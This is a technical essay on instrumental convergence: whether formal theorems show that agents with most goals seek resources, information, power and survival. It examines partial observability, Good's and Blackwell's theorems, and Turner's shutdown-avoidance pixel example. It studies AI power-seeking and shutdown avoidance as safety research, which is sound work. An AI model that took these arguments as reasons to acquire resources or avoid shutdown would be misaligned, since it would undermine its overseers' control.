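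Suppose two safes in different regions have the same password, and both will seal permanently after the next step. An agent that has just read the note can allocate *password* to only one, so it opens that safe and loses the other. Without the deadline, it could open both in turn and lose nothing, because only the final state counts.

A modeller can get around this within the existing rules by letting the note return two elements, one for each safe, but must then list every use of a fact in advance and supply a copy for each. Disjoint allocation thus makes passwords inconvenient to model. Guidance is worthless because an agent that already knows the best plan wouldn't need even one copy of it, not because of disjoint allocation.

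### Adding ignorance to the model

Guidance can have value in the model only if the agent is uncertain about its world. The change to the model below and the worked example after it are derived here, not taken from Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

*Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of automated planning, conformant and contingent. In conformant planning, the agent knows only a set of possible starting states and must reach its goal with certainty, without feedback. Contingent planning adds sensors, so the plan can depend on what the agent observes.

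The 2022 survey *Answer Set Planning* illustrates the difference with a robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows the window is closed, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock switches between locked and unlocked, so, as the survey notes, no fixed sequence of actions works from both starting states. But the robot can always succeed by checking the window first and flipping the lock only if the window is unlocked.

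The repaired model makes two changes:

- The starting state is random, and the agent knows the probabilities. Each action still has a definite result in each state.
- After each step, the agent observes something from each region, depending on the region's state and the action it took there. It picks the contingent strategy with the highest expected utility.

Let *u* be the best expected utility the agent can get outside region *i* without resources or observations from it. Most of the proof of theorem 2 carries over. The agent can combine a cheap lunch in region *i* with a strategy *b* elsewhere, provided that the lunch supplies the resources *b* needs in every possible starting state. If a mine contains coal in only some of those states, for example, *b* must include a plan for when there is none. Indifference still means that region *i* contributes the same constant to utility on every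 branch.

The proof fails at the claim that an agent with only null actions in region *i* can't get more than *u* elsewhere. Looking at region *i* is a null action because it returns no new resources. But the agent can use what it sees there to choose better actions in other regions than it could have chosen without looking.

A null action can be informative even without a sensor. Suppose a machine keeps the agent's coin in one state and returns it in another. The agent gets nothing new either way, but it learns the machine's state by checking whether it still has the coin.

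The original argument still holds if the starting state of region *i* is statistically independent of the rest of the universe. In that case, what the agent observes there is noise, and using noise to choose among plans can't do better than following the best plan.

If the regions are correlated, one of two ways to get a valid theorem is to raise the baseline. Let *u*⁺ be the best expected utility outside region *i* for an agent that gets no resources from the region but learns the region's starting state at the outset. Such an agent can work out anything it would have observed there, so a strategy that takes only null actions in the region can't do better than *u*⁺ elsewhere. If *b* has an expected utility above *u*⁺, every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region *i* on at least one branch. This is still a theorem about ordinary resources, which now have to be worth more than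 anything the agent could learn from the region.

The other way is to change the definition of a null action. An action is *idle* if it returns no new resources and everything the agent gets back, including the observation, is the same in every state the region might be in. A strategy that is idle in region *i* gets neither resources nor knowledge there, so it can't get more than *u* elsewhere. If some feasible strategy gets more than *u* elsewhere, every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent must take resources from region *i* or learn something from it.

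This version treats information as worth collecting, but it assumes that using region *i* is worthwhile for the goal in question. It doesn't show that collecting information is worthwhile for most goals.

Theorem 1 also needs to require that a cheap lunch not destroy observations that the agent was going to use. Suppose region *i* is a paper map that the agent can burn for energy. In the original model, an agent that is indifferent to the region loses nothing by burning it. In the repaired model, the agent might lose guidance that the rest of its strategy depends on. An agent can therefore have a reason to leave a region intact even if it doesn't care about the region itself, but only until it has made the observations it needs.

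### Two cells and one unit of energy

A small version of the Bit Universe shows how resources and knowledge interact. There are two cells, each in its own region. One holds a 0 and the other a 1, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. Flipping a cell takes one unit of energy, and the agent can't burn bits for energy or see the result of a flip.

| Expected number of 1s | Doesn't know which cell is 0 | Knows which cell is 0 |
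| --- | --- | --- |
| No energy | 1 | 1 |
| One unit of energy | 1 | 2 |

Without energy, the agent can't change anything, so it ends up with one 1 whatever it knows. With energy but no knowledge, it can leave the cells alone and keep one 1, or flip a cell and end up with either two 1s or none, which also averages one. Only an agent with both energy and knowledge can reliably flip the 0 and end up with two 1s.

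If the answer is on a note in a third region, this becomes a counterexample to the unrepaired proof of theorem 2. Suppose the agent already has the energy. If it doesn't look at the third region, it can expect at most *u* = 1. But if it reads the note, which is a null action, it can then get *u* = 2.

The case also affects the theorem's conclusion about ordinary resources. Suppose instead that the agent has no energy, but a unit is available as a free lunch in another region. An agent that knows which cell is 0 must collect it, since 2 > 1. An agent that doesn't know, and can't find out, gains nothing by collecting it. The incentive to seize resources can therefore depend on knowing how to use them, and in the original model the agent is assumed to know this.

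This doesn't depend on the agent valuing both cells equally. Suppose it gives them nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂. Each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and flipping it without knowing its value doesn't change that, so expected utility stays at (w₁ + w₂)/2 with energy alone. It also stays there with knowledge alone, but rises to w₁ + w₂ with both. Agents that want 0s, or a 1 in one cell and a 0 in the other, also benefit only from having both.

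However, the value of information here depends on utility adding up over regions. Suppose the agent wants the two cells to match. They start out different, so flipping either one makes them match. The agent can then achieve its goal with energy alone, and knowing which cell is 0 doesn't help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model excludes this goal if the cells are in separate regions, because neither cell has its own value to add to the other's.

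The lack of feedback also matters. If the agent could see the result of each flip and had three units of energy, it could start by flipping either cell. If both cells were then 1, it would stop. Otherwise both would be 0, and it would flip each of them. It would always end up with two 1s, so the extra energy would substitute for the note.

### Agents that can't compute everything

The repaired model still gives the agent unlimited ability to reason. Suppose the code of a safe is the last four digits of the trillionth prime number. The agent doesn't need a note or a sensor to learn the code, because an ideal reasoner already assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from mathematics. A real computer would have to calculate the code or look it up.

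Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest extending their model to agents with limited reasoning. They think this could reveal further convergent goals specific to such agents, including gaining computing power, gaining information about logical truths that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational. They don't prove any theorems about these goals. They say their current model can't be used to determine when a limited agent would start to pursue convergent goals, though they expect a sufficiently powerful one to strip a region of resources if it could figure out how.

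Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a crude way to represent computing power as a resource. The agent's actions have effects only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain items, after which it can act more often. But this only makes the agent faster. It still knows the best plan from the start, so it never uses the extra computing power to find out what to do.

This leaves out a case from the paper's introduction. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. The agent in the model wouldn't need the supercomputers, because one of its available action sequences is to write out the proof.

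## When does free information help every goal?

Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. This is called Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. It applies to agents that are uncertain about their world. The models of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave out such agents. The theorem is the best formal support for listing information among the convergent instrumental goals. However, the gain can be zero, and the theorem doesn't cover information that isn't free.

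### Two proofs

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. The bet gains $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't, and the agent cares only about money. Before deciding, the agent can listen to a tipster for free.

Suppose the agent gives the horse a 40% chance of winning and thinks there is a 40% chance that the tipster will forecast a win. A forecast of a win would raise its estimate of the horse's chance to 70%, and a forecast of a loss would lower it to 20%. Without the tip, betting loses 20 cents on average, so the agent doesn't bet and gains nothing. With the tip, it bets only if the tipster forecasts a win, and when it bets, it gains 40 cents on average. The tip is therefore worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 cents.

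One proof of the theorem relies on the fact that an informed agent can ignore what it has learned. Let *a*\* be the best action without the signal. After any observation, the agent can still take *a*\*, so the best action at that point is at least as good as *a*\*. If the agent took *a*\* after every observation, its average result would be the same as if it had never looked. Choosing the best action after each observation therefore can't do worse on average than *a*\* alone. In symbols, with *s* for the hidden state,

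Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*, *o*) · *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ maxₐ Σₒ Σₛ P(*s*, *o*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

The two sides differ only in whether the agent picks its action after or before the observation. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. If a government picks the tax regime that maximizes income in each US state separately, total income will be at least as high as under the best single national regime.

The other proof uses the fact that the best expected utility is a convex function of the agent's beliefs. Let *p* be the agent's probability that Red Rum wins. Betting has an expected value of 2*p* − 1 and not betting has a value of 0, so the best expected value is V(*p*) = max(0, 2*p* − 1). The graph of V is flat up to *p* = ½ and then rises. It is convex, which means a straight line between any two of its points never lies below it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026)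 explains that the best expected utility is convex for any decision problem and any number of hidden states, because each action's expected utility is linear in the probabilities and the largest of several linear functions is convex.

A Bayesian agent's current probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the signal. Here, 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. The expected value with the tip is the same weighted average of V(0.7) = 0.4 and V(0.2) = 0, which is 0.16. This is the height at *p* = 0.4 of the straight line joining those two points on the graph of V. The graph's own height there is V(0.4) = 0, so the tip is worth the gap of 0.16. Because V is convex, the gap is never negative.

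The gap is zero if the same action is best after every observation. Suppose the tipster is less reliable, so that a forecast of a win raises the horse's chance only to 45%. The agent then never bets, and the tip is worth nothing. But an agent with more finely graded choices could still use it. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability *x* that the horse will win, and pays a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if it wins and *x*² if it loses. The best report is the forecaster's actual probability of a win, *p*, which gives an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). The unreliable tip lowers this penalty from 0.24 to 0.23 on average.

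In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms found this idea in two unpublished manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Ramsey assumed that the agent adjusts its action continuously and that its best choice shifts with its beliefs. The graph of V is then strictly convex, so every signal that changes the relevant probability has positive value.

### The conditions on "free"

The proofs rely on four assumptions:

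- **Expected utility.** The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, both before and after the observation, and knows in advance that it will.
- **Bayesian updating.** It revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and knows this in advance too.
- **No cost.** Looking takes no money or time and leaves the agent with the same actions and payoffs as before.
- **Independence.** Neither looking nor the choice of action changes the odds of the hidden states. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello, asked whether a match is dry, has already lit it to make sure.

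Ahmed and Salow describe cases where an agent is better off refusing free information, and conclude that Good's premises are contentious even though his proof is valid.

Skyrms shows that the theorem is broader than Good's version in one respect, because the agent doesn't need to observe anything outside itself. It only has to trust the coming change in its beliefs, meaning that if it supposes it will end up with certain probabilities, it adopts them now. The theorem can therefore apply to thinking as well as observation. For example, an agent that is unsure of the last four digits of the trillionth prime can treat them as a hidden state and the calculation as a signal. If the calculation costs nothing, the agent can't expect to do worse by running it. Computation can then guide the agent, unlike in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

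### Better and worse signals

Good's theorem compares having a signal with not having one. If an agent has to choose between two signals, the better one may depend on the agent's goal. Blackwell's theorem identifies the pairs in which one signal is at least as good as the other for every goal.

Suppose a test has three possible readings, and the agent wants to know which of two states it is in. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, uses these probabilities:

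| State | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Now suppose an assistant reads the test and reports only "low" or "high", tossing a coin if the reading is in the middle. In state 1 the report is "low" 75% of the time, and in state 2 it is "high" 75% of the time. The report is a *garbling* of the test, meaning that someone who sees the test could produce the report by adding noise. Someone who sees only the report can't reproduce the test this way. If the two states are equally likely beforehand, a low reading raises the probability of state 1 to about 0.86, while a report of "low" raises it only to 0.75, and adding noise to the report can't raise it further.

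By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning the first with noise added. The "if" direction holds because an agent with the better signal can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the worse one. The converse is harder to prove. If no added noise turns signal X into signal Y, an agent does better with Y in some decision problem.

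"At least as good" again allows for ties. If the agent earns 1 for naming the state correctly and 0 otherwise, it averages 0.75 with either the test or the report, because after a middle reading it can only guess. If the agent can also choose a safe action that pays 0.8 in both states, it always does so with the report and gets 0.8, but with the test it does so only after a middle reading and averages 0.84.

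Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the equivalence for two hidden states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. Good's theorem follows as a special case, because pure noise is a garbling of every signal and is worth no more than having no signal.

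Blackwell's 1951 paper calls one signal more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent can attain with the first everything it can attain with the second. This definition, which Blackwell took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, compares what agents can bring about and does not depend on their goals. Tarsney defines power similarly.

### Random goals and three grades of convergence

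Tarsney makes "most goals" precise by imagining an agent whose utility function is random. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and each has a utility between 0 and 1. The probability distribution over utility functions can be anything that meets three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- It is *regular*: it rules nothing out, so any region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
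- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally.

A random agent maximizes expected utility with such a function and picks at random between equally good options. Suppose it can choose between two situations, one of which ranks higher on some scale, such as power. Pursuing a higher rank is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

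Tarsney's simplest measure of power is inclusion. One situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers, and strictly more if it also offers a lottery the other doesn't.

**Proposition 1.** Power as inclusion is weakly convergent, and strictly more power is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent.

The weak part holds because the best lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one. The strict part concerns a lottery *l* that belongs only to the larger set. An agent can randomize between strategies, so the smaller set has no dents or holes, and a flat surface can separate it from *l*. Some utility function therefore gives *l* an expected utility at least δ higher than anything in the smaller set, for some δ > 0. If each outcome's utility changes by less than δ/2, *l* is still better than everything in the smaller set. These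 nearby utility functions fill a region with positive volume, so a random agent has a positive probability of strictly preferring the larger set, and it never strictly prefers the smaller one. Convergence isn't absolute because other agents may find their best lottery in both sets and be indifferent.

Interiority is the more demanding measure. A lottery is in the interior of a set if moving a little probability from any outcome to any other gives a lottery that is still in the set. By this measure, one situation gives more power than another if every lottery available in the second is in the interior of the set of lotteries available in the first.

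**Proposition 2.** Power as interiority is absolutely convergent.

The proof starts with the agent's best lottery in the smaller set. If the agent has a non-uniform utility function, it prefers some outcome to another. In the larger set, it can shift a little of that lottery's probability from the worse outcome to the better one, which raises its expected utility. Every such agent therefore strictly prefers the larger set.

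### Information as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney applies these results to information. Suppose an agent can observe a signal before choosing among *n* actions. If it declines the signal, it gets the lottery of whichever action it chooses. If it accepts, it can still take the same action whatever it observes, and the resulting lotteries average out to the original one. Accepting therefore keeps every lottery that was available without the signal, and may add new ones because the agent can also vary its action with what it observes. Tarsney concludes that propositions 1 and 2 subsume the claim that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal, and intends the argument to also cover cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from the evidence it already has.

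A drinks machine has three unlabelled buttons, one each for tea, coffee and cocoa. All arrangements are equally likely, and the agent gets one press. Without further information, the agent has a one-third chance of each drink whichever button it presses. A chart on the wall shows which button is which. Reading it doesn't change the machine, but it lets the agent get any drink for certain or, by randomizing, any mixture of chances over the three.

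The chart passes the interiority test because the original lottery gives positive probability to every drink, so with the chart the agent can shift a little probability in any direction. By proposition 2, every agent that isn't indifferent between all three drinks strictly gains by reading the chart.

The result changes if the machine also has a fourth button, labelled "tea", which lets the agent get tea for certain without the chart. A certainty of tea can't be in the interior of any set of lotteries, because the probability of tea can't go above 1. An agent that likes tea best presses the labelled button and gains nothing from the chart.

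| Drinks machine | Without the chart | With the chart | Who gains from the chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three unlabelled buttons | One-third chance of each drink | Any drink | Everyone who isn't indifferent between all three |
| The same, plus a labelled tea button | Tea, or one-third chance of each drink | Any drink | Everyone who prefers coffee or cocoa to tea |
| All buttons labelled | Any drink | Any drink | Nobody |

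The same problem arises whenever an agent can secure some outcome for certain without the signal. If there are *n* possible outcomes, then by symmetry a random agent has at least a 1/*n* chance of having that outcome as a favourite. An agent with that favourite cannot gain from any signal, so absolute convergence fails.

Absolute convergence also fails if the agent can rule out an outcome for certain without the signal. Suppose cocoa is sold out and there are two unlabelled buttons, for tea and coffee. The probability of cocoa is 0 and can't go lower, so the original lottery isn't in the interior of any set. An agent that likes tea and coffee equally, and cocoa less, gains nothing from a chart, and Tarsney's three conditions allow such agents to have positive probability. Every agent that prefers tea to coffee, or coffee to tea, still gains, so adding a condition that gives ties zero probability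 would restore the result in this case.

### Every goal or most goals

For free information, the weak result is stronger than anything Turner and colleagues prove about options. Their theorems allow a minority of goals to do worse with the larger set, like the two in six that favour the ghost in Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example. In the drinks example, an agent has no reason to avoid the chart under any of the six rankings. The proof for information doesn't permute utilities, because the informed agent's lotteries include the original ones, whereas Pac-Man's larger set includes only a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

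This also protects Good's theorem from one of Thorstad's objections. Thorstad argues that counting permuted goals reveals little about how a given agent will behave, because the agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. The theorem applies to each agent's own values, but only because the agent gives up nothing by accepting the signal, whereas Pac-Man gives up an outcome that some goals rank first by going right.

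The claim that free information helps every goal also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it gathers the information, except for how that affects what else it can get. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes small-world decisions, in which different choices can lead to the same outcome, from grand-world decisions, in which outcomes are described in enough detail to tell the choices apart. He argues that real agents face grand-world decisions. "Tea after reading the chart" and "tea without reading it" are then different outcomes, and an agent might prefer the second to anything it could get by reading.

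In a grand-world version of the drinks machine, the lotteries available with the chart include a relabelled copy of those available without it, rather than the originals. In the copy, each "without reading" outcome becomes the matching "after reading" outcome. Tarsney proves that a relabelled copy is enough for weak convergence, so a random agent is still at least as likely to read the chart as not. But the claim now covers most goals instead of all.

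If the six outcomes have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that reads the chart gets the best of three utilities, and one that doesn't gets the average of the other three. The best of three is below *m* with probability *m*³, and when *m* is the average of three uniform draws, the mean of *m*³ is 1/6. So five random agents in six read the chart, and the sixth prefers to press a button without reading it.

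Gallow is more doubtful about the value of knowledge. He finds that random goals favour acts that leave less to chance, but suggests that cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. That doesn't hold for the drinks machine, where an agent that plans to read the chart can't predict which button it will press but knows which drink it will get.

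### Birthday candles

A defender of Good's theorem can reply that if an agent dislikes looking, looking isn't free. Ahmed and Salow use "free" this way, ruling out anything the agent considers a drawback. This keeps the theorem true for every goal, but makes it look more like a matter of definition.

Gallow raises this problem for power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is valuable by definition, in the same sense that cost-free birthday candles are valuable. This doesn't show that superintelligent AI will collect birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, and that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs that inclusion and interiority don't allow for, but he replies that the propositions also have consequences for what agents will give up. If a situation is better by interiority, every agent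 with a non-uniform utility function will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. If it is better only by inclusion, some agents will accept a risk and others won't, but no agent will accept a risk to get the smaller set instead.

The drinks machine shows that this reply establishes more than a matter of definition. Suppose that an agent trying to read the chart has a probability *p* of getting its least favourite drink instead of a choice. Its utility is 1 for its favourite drink, 0 for its least favourite and *m* for the other. Pressing a button blindly has an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/3 and trying to read the chart has one of 1 − *p*, so the agent tries if *p* is below (2 − *m*)/3. Since *m* is at most 1, this limit is never less than one third. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the drinks will therefore accept a 30% risk of getting its least favourite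 in order to read the chart.

The limit depends on what the agent could lose. If the danger is a scalded hand, with a utility of 0, and the drinks are worth 1, 0.99 and 0.98, the agent will accept at most a 1% risk. If its preferences among the drinks are weaker, it will accept less risk, so no risk, however small, is acceptable to every agent that would benefit from the chart.

Tarsney's reply works less well for inclusion alone. A free birthday candle that the agent can throw away without a trace also adds lotteries and removes none, so by proposition 1 it is strictly convergent too. The difference between information and candles therefore has to come from how many goals benefit and how much risk each goal justifies. For the chart, both depend on what the agent could already do without it. Nearly every goal justifies a substantial risk to read the chart when the machine has three unlabelled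 buttons, but none justifies any risk when the machine is fully labelled.

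## Do the power-seeking theorems survive partial observability?

The power-seeking theorems mostly survive partial observability, as long as the number of possible outcomes is finite and one set of options contains a copy of the other. Turner's argument for this makes no reference to states, but it is guaranteed to work only when the agent learns nothing from its observations. A weaker result holds for information itself. If the agent can look without giving anything up, and looking changes nothing except that the agent has looked, then looking is at least as good as not looking for at least half of the goals in every orbit (the set of all permuted versions of a goal). The advantage can be small, and losing one action or a little time can cancel it.

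### Lotteries instead of states

In 2021, Turner and colleagues left partial observability to future work. Turner had expected the extension to be very hard, but then worked out the basics in half an hour of conversation. The proofs turned out to need only a finite set of lotteries, a utility for each outcome, and an agent that maximizes expected utility, not an MDP.

We can write a lottery as a list of probabilities, one per outcome, and a goal as a list of utilities in the same order. Expected utility is the sum of the products of matching entries, just as a policy's value in an MDP is the sum over states of discounted visits times reward. The only fact about these lists that the swapping argument uses is that relabelling the outcomes the same way in both leaves the sum unchanged.

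For an agent that can't see the state, Turner takes an outcome to be an *observation history*, everything the agent sees from start to finish. At each step, the agent picks one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many observations. The probability of each observation can depend on everything the agent has done and seen so far, and the process ends after a fixed number of steps. This description contains no states, so it applies regardless of how much of the state the agent sees. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* assumes the environment is "finite and fully observable". Using observation histories removes the need for full observability, but the environment still has to be finite.

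### Flipping pixels

In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels for 50 steps. At each step it picks a pixel, which then changes colour. If it picks the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees.

A dead agent can expect only one observation history. An agent that starts with the second pixel instead has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can bring about 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories. A permutation can swap the utility of any one of these with that of the dead agent's history. For every goal over observation histories, the permuted versions that strictly favour survival therefore outnumber those that strictly favour death by at least 10¹⁹⁶ to 1.

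The size of the majority depends on what the agent's goal can distinguish. Turner compares three types of goal, which are easiest to compare with only four pixels:

| What the goal scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Tendency to survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | Extremely strong |
| Average reward, with the last image lasting forever | 1 | 8 | Moderate |
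| Everything the agent sees and does | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | None |

The middle row is the MDP case. A reward function scores each image separately, and if the last image stays on the screen forever, it alone determines the average reward. Turner counts 16 possible last images, because four pixels can form 16 patterns. But every step flips exactly one pixel, so the starting image determines whether the number of black pixels after 50 steps is even or odd. Only eight patterns are reachable, and the guaranteed majority is 8 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. This correction doesn't affect Turner's point that state rewards give a far smaller majority than goals over whole histories.

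In the last row, the goal covers *action-observation histories*, so it also depends on what the agent did. A dead agent can still choose actions, and each sequence of actions now counts as a separate outcome. Every history after survival can be paired with one after death, so exactly as many permuted goals strictly favour dying as strictly favour surviving. Turner says the best behaviour for such goals will tend to look like "random twitching".

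The tendency to survive therefore arises because a dead agent's actions make no difference to what it sees. If the screen also displayed the agent's last action, goals over observation histories would show no such tendency either. Thorstad makes a related change to the model as an objection, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad suggests that a sophisticated agent might value all these states about equally, in which case the number of states would do little to predict its behaviour.

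### Agents that don't maximize

Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument about lotteries to agents that don't choose the best option. Their theorem A.13 covers any rule for choosing among lotteries that depends only on their expected utilities. This includes satisficers, which pick at random among all options above some threshold, and agents that pick better options more often than worse ones without always picking the best. It even includes agents that minimize expected utility.

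Let A and B be subsets of C, the agent's full set of options. Suppose that B contains *n* copies of A, and that each relabelling that produces a copy leaves C as a whole unchanged. Then in every orbit, the goals that make the agent more likely to choose from B outnumber those that make it more likely to choose from A by at least *n* to 1.

The proof for one copy uses the fact that relabelling the lotteries and the utilities in the same way leaves every expected utility and choice probability unchanged. If a goal makes A more likely than B, then under the relabelled goal the copy of A inside B is as likely as A was before, and A is at most as likely as B was before. The relabelled goal therefore makes B more likely than A.

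The theorem doesn't depend on what the agent can see, so it applies to lotteries that come from a POMDP. But Turner and Tadepalli write that they "currently do not see how to apply" their general result to POMDPs with infinitely many states. That limitation does not contradict Turner's half-hour extension, which assumes finitely many observations and a fixed number of steps.

### Observations that teach nothing

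Turner notes that the theorems always apply when observations are deterministic. Each strategy then leads to a single history with certainty, and any such history can be swapped with any other, so the probabilities always match.

If an agent knows its environment and the environment is deterministic, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it can predict everything it will see, so its observations have no value to it. The agent can learn from an observation only if it was unsure what it would see. In that case, its strategies lead to lotteries over several histories, and the probabilities in one lottery may not match those in another.

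A reader of Turner's argument gave an example, and Turner agreed that the theorems don't cover it. Suppose flipping one pixel also turns on an orange or a purple light, each with probability ½, while flipping another turns on a red, green or blue light, each with probability ⅓. The stochasticity is again irregular, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other. The proof therefore fails, even though the lights carry no information about the rest of the world.

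With noise, we also can't infer the number of choices from the number of histories. Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms. In the quiet room, it chooses whether to turn a screen red or green. In the coin room, the screen first shows the result of a coin toss, and then the agent makes the same choice. The quiet room has two observation histories and the coin room has four. If counting histories were enough to predict which room agents enter, two thirds of random agents would enter the coin room.

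In fact, slightly fewer than half do. Let every history have an independent utility, uniform between 0 and 1. In the quiet room, the agent gets the larger of two utilities, which averages ⅔. In the coin room, it gets the larger of two after heads and the larger of another two after tails. Its expected utility *a* is the mean of those two maxima, which also averages ⅔ but varies less. The quiet room is worth less than *a* with probability *a*², and

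E[*a*²] = variance + mean² = 1/36 + 16/36 = 17/36

So 17 agents in 36 enter the coin room. The coin toss doubles the number of histories, but the agent can't choose between heads and tails.

### Beliefs as states

A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP over belief states, but two features of beliefs make it difficult to apply the 2021 theorems directly to this "belief MDP".

The 2021 theorems require a finite number of states, but there is a continuum of possible beliefs, even about two hidden states. A time limit solves this because the agent can then reach only finitely many beliefs. In the tiger problem, the agent's belief depends only on how many more roars it has heard from the left than from the right, so after *k* rounds of listening it can hold only *k* + 1 beliefs. Without a time limit, it can reach infinitely many. An infinite set of options may also have no best member, and Turner says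 a few key results then break. He suggests that the finite case may be enough, since a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes.

The other difficulty concerns which goals to count. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for a belief is an average of the rewards for the hidden states:

ρ(*b*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) · R(*s*)

Suppose the tiger is on the left or the right, and consider three beliefs: certain of left, certain of right, and even odds. If the first two have rewards of 1 and 0, the third must have a reward of ½. But the theorems for MDPs permute rewards freely among states, which here are beliefs. The rewards 1, ½ and 0 then have six arrangements:

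| Reward at even odds | Number of arrangements | What the agent wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 2 | The tiger to be on a particular side |
| 0 | 2 | Partly to be certain |
| 1 | 2 | Partly to be uncertain |

Only two of the six come from a goal about the tiger. The other four belong to agents that value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is a claim only about means, so counting all six would mix these agents with those that use information to achieve something else.

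Engineers sometimes deliberately use rewards of this kind in a model called a ρ-POMDP. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) explains that rewards for states deal with uncertainty only indirectly, so engineers who want a machine to gather information may reward the belief itself, for example by how much information the machine has gained. One reward in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) measures how far the belief is from giving every state the same probability. Maximizing this distance suits a machine that controls its own sensors, while minimizing it suits covert or privacy-preserving control, where more uncertainty is better.

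These rewards also differ mathematically. *Entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, has a curved graph. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) points out that representing an entropy reward exactly takes infinitely many linear functions, whereas a finite number can represent the whole value function for many ordinary POMDPs.

A modeller can exclude these extra agents by permuting the rewards of hidden states instead of beliefs. Each strategy then corresponds to a list of its expected discounted visits to each hidden state. Such a list works like a lottery, so the swapping argument applies to it.

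A POMDP with nine states shows how this works. From the start, the agent can go to *s*₁ or *s*₂. At *s*₁, one action leads to *x*₁ or *y*₁ and the other leads to *x*₂ or *y*₂. At *s*₂, both actions lead to *x*₃ or *y*₃. In each case, the agent reaches the *x* state with probability 0.7 and the *y* state with probability 0.3, and then stays there. Swapping *s*₂ with *s*₁, *x*₃ with *x*₁ and *y*₃ with *y*₁ turns the only option at *s*₂ into one of the two options at *s*₁. For most reward functions, going to *s*₁ is therefore at least as good as going to *s*₂.

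In this POMDP, the agent receives the same observation at every step, so it never finds out which state it has reached. Its belief still changes, but it can predict how. The example confirms that an agent can have reason to keep its options open without seeing the state, but it can't show that the agent has reason to gather information, because the observations provide none. If the probabilities at *s*₂ were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the copy would disappear, as with the coloured lights.

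### A limited result for looking

The theorems do apply to looking if the two branches match closely enough. This section derives that result itself rather than taking it from Turner or Tarsney, although it uses the same swapping argument.

Suppose a machine has two buttons and one of two equally likely wirings. Each combination of button and wiring gives a different prize, so there are four prizes. A diagram on the wall shows the wiring. As in the grand-world version of the drinks machine, the agent may care whether it has read the diagram, so there are eight outcomes, two for each prize depending on whether the agent has read it.

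The result requires three conditions:

- Every action that is available without looking is still available after looking.
- Taking the same action whatever the signal gives the same prizes, with the same probabilities, as taking that action without looking.
- The agent may care whether it looked, but it doesn't care what the signal was, except as a guide to action.

The branch where the agent looks then contains a copy of the branch where it doesn't, as in the drinks machine example. The relabelling swaps each outcome reached without looking with the matching outcome reached after looking.

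Suppose a goal strictly favours staying blind, with the agent able to get 0.7 without looking and at most 0.6 by looking. After the swap, the agent can get at least 0.7 by looking, because it can ignore the signal. Without looking, it can get at most 0.6, because its blind lotteries are now worth what looking and ignoring the signal was worth before the swap. The swapped goal therefore strictly favours looking. Different goals have different swapped versions, so in every orbit at least as many goals strictly favour looking as strictly favour staying blind. Counting ties, at least half of each orbit weakly favours looking.

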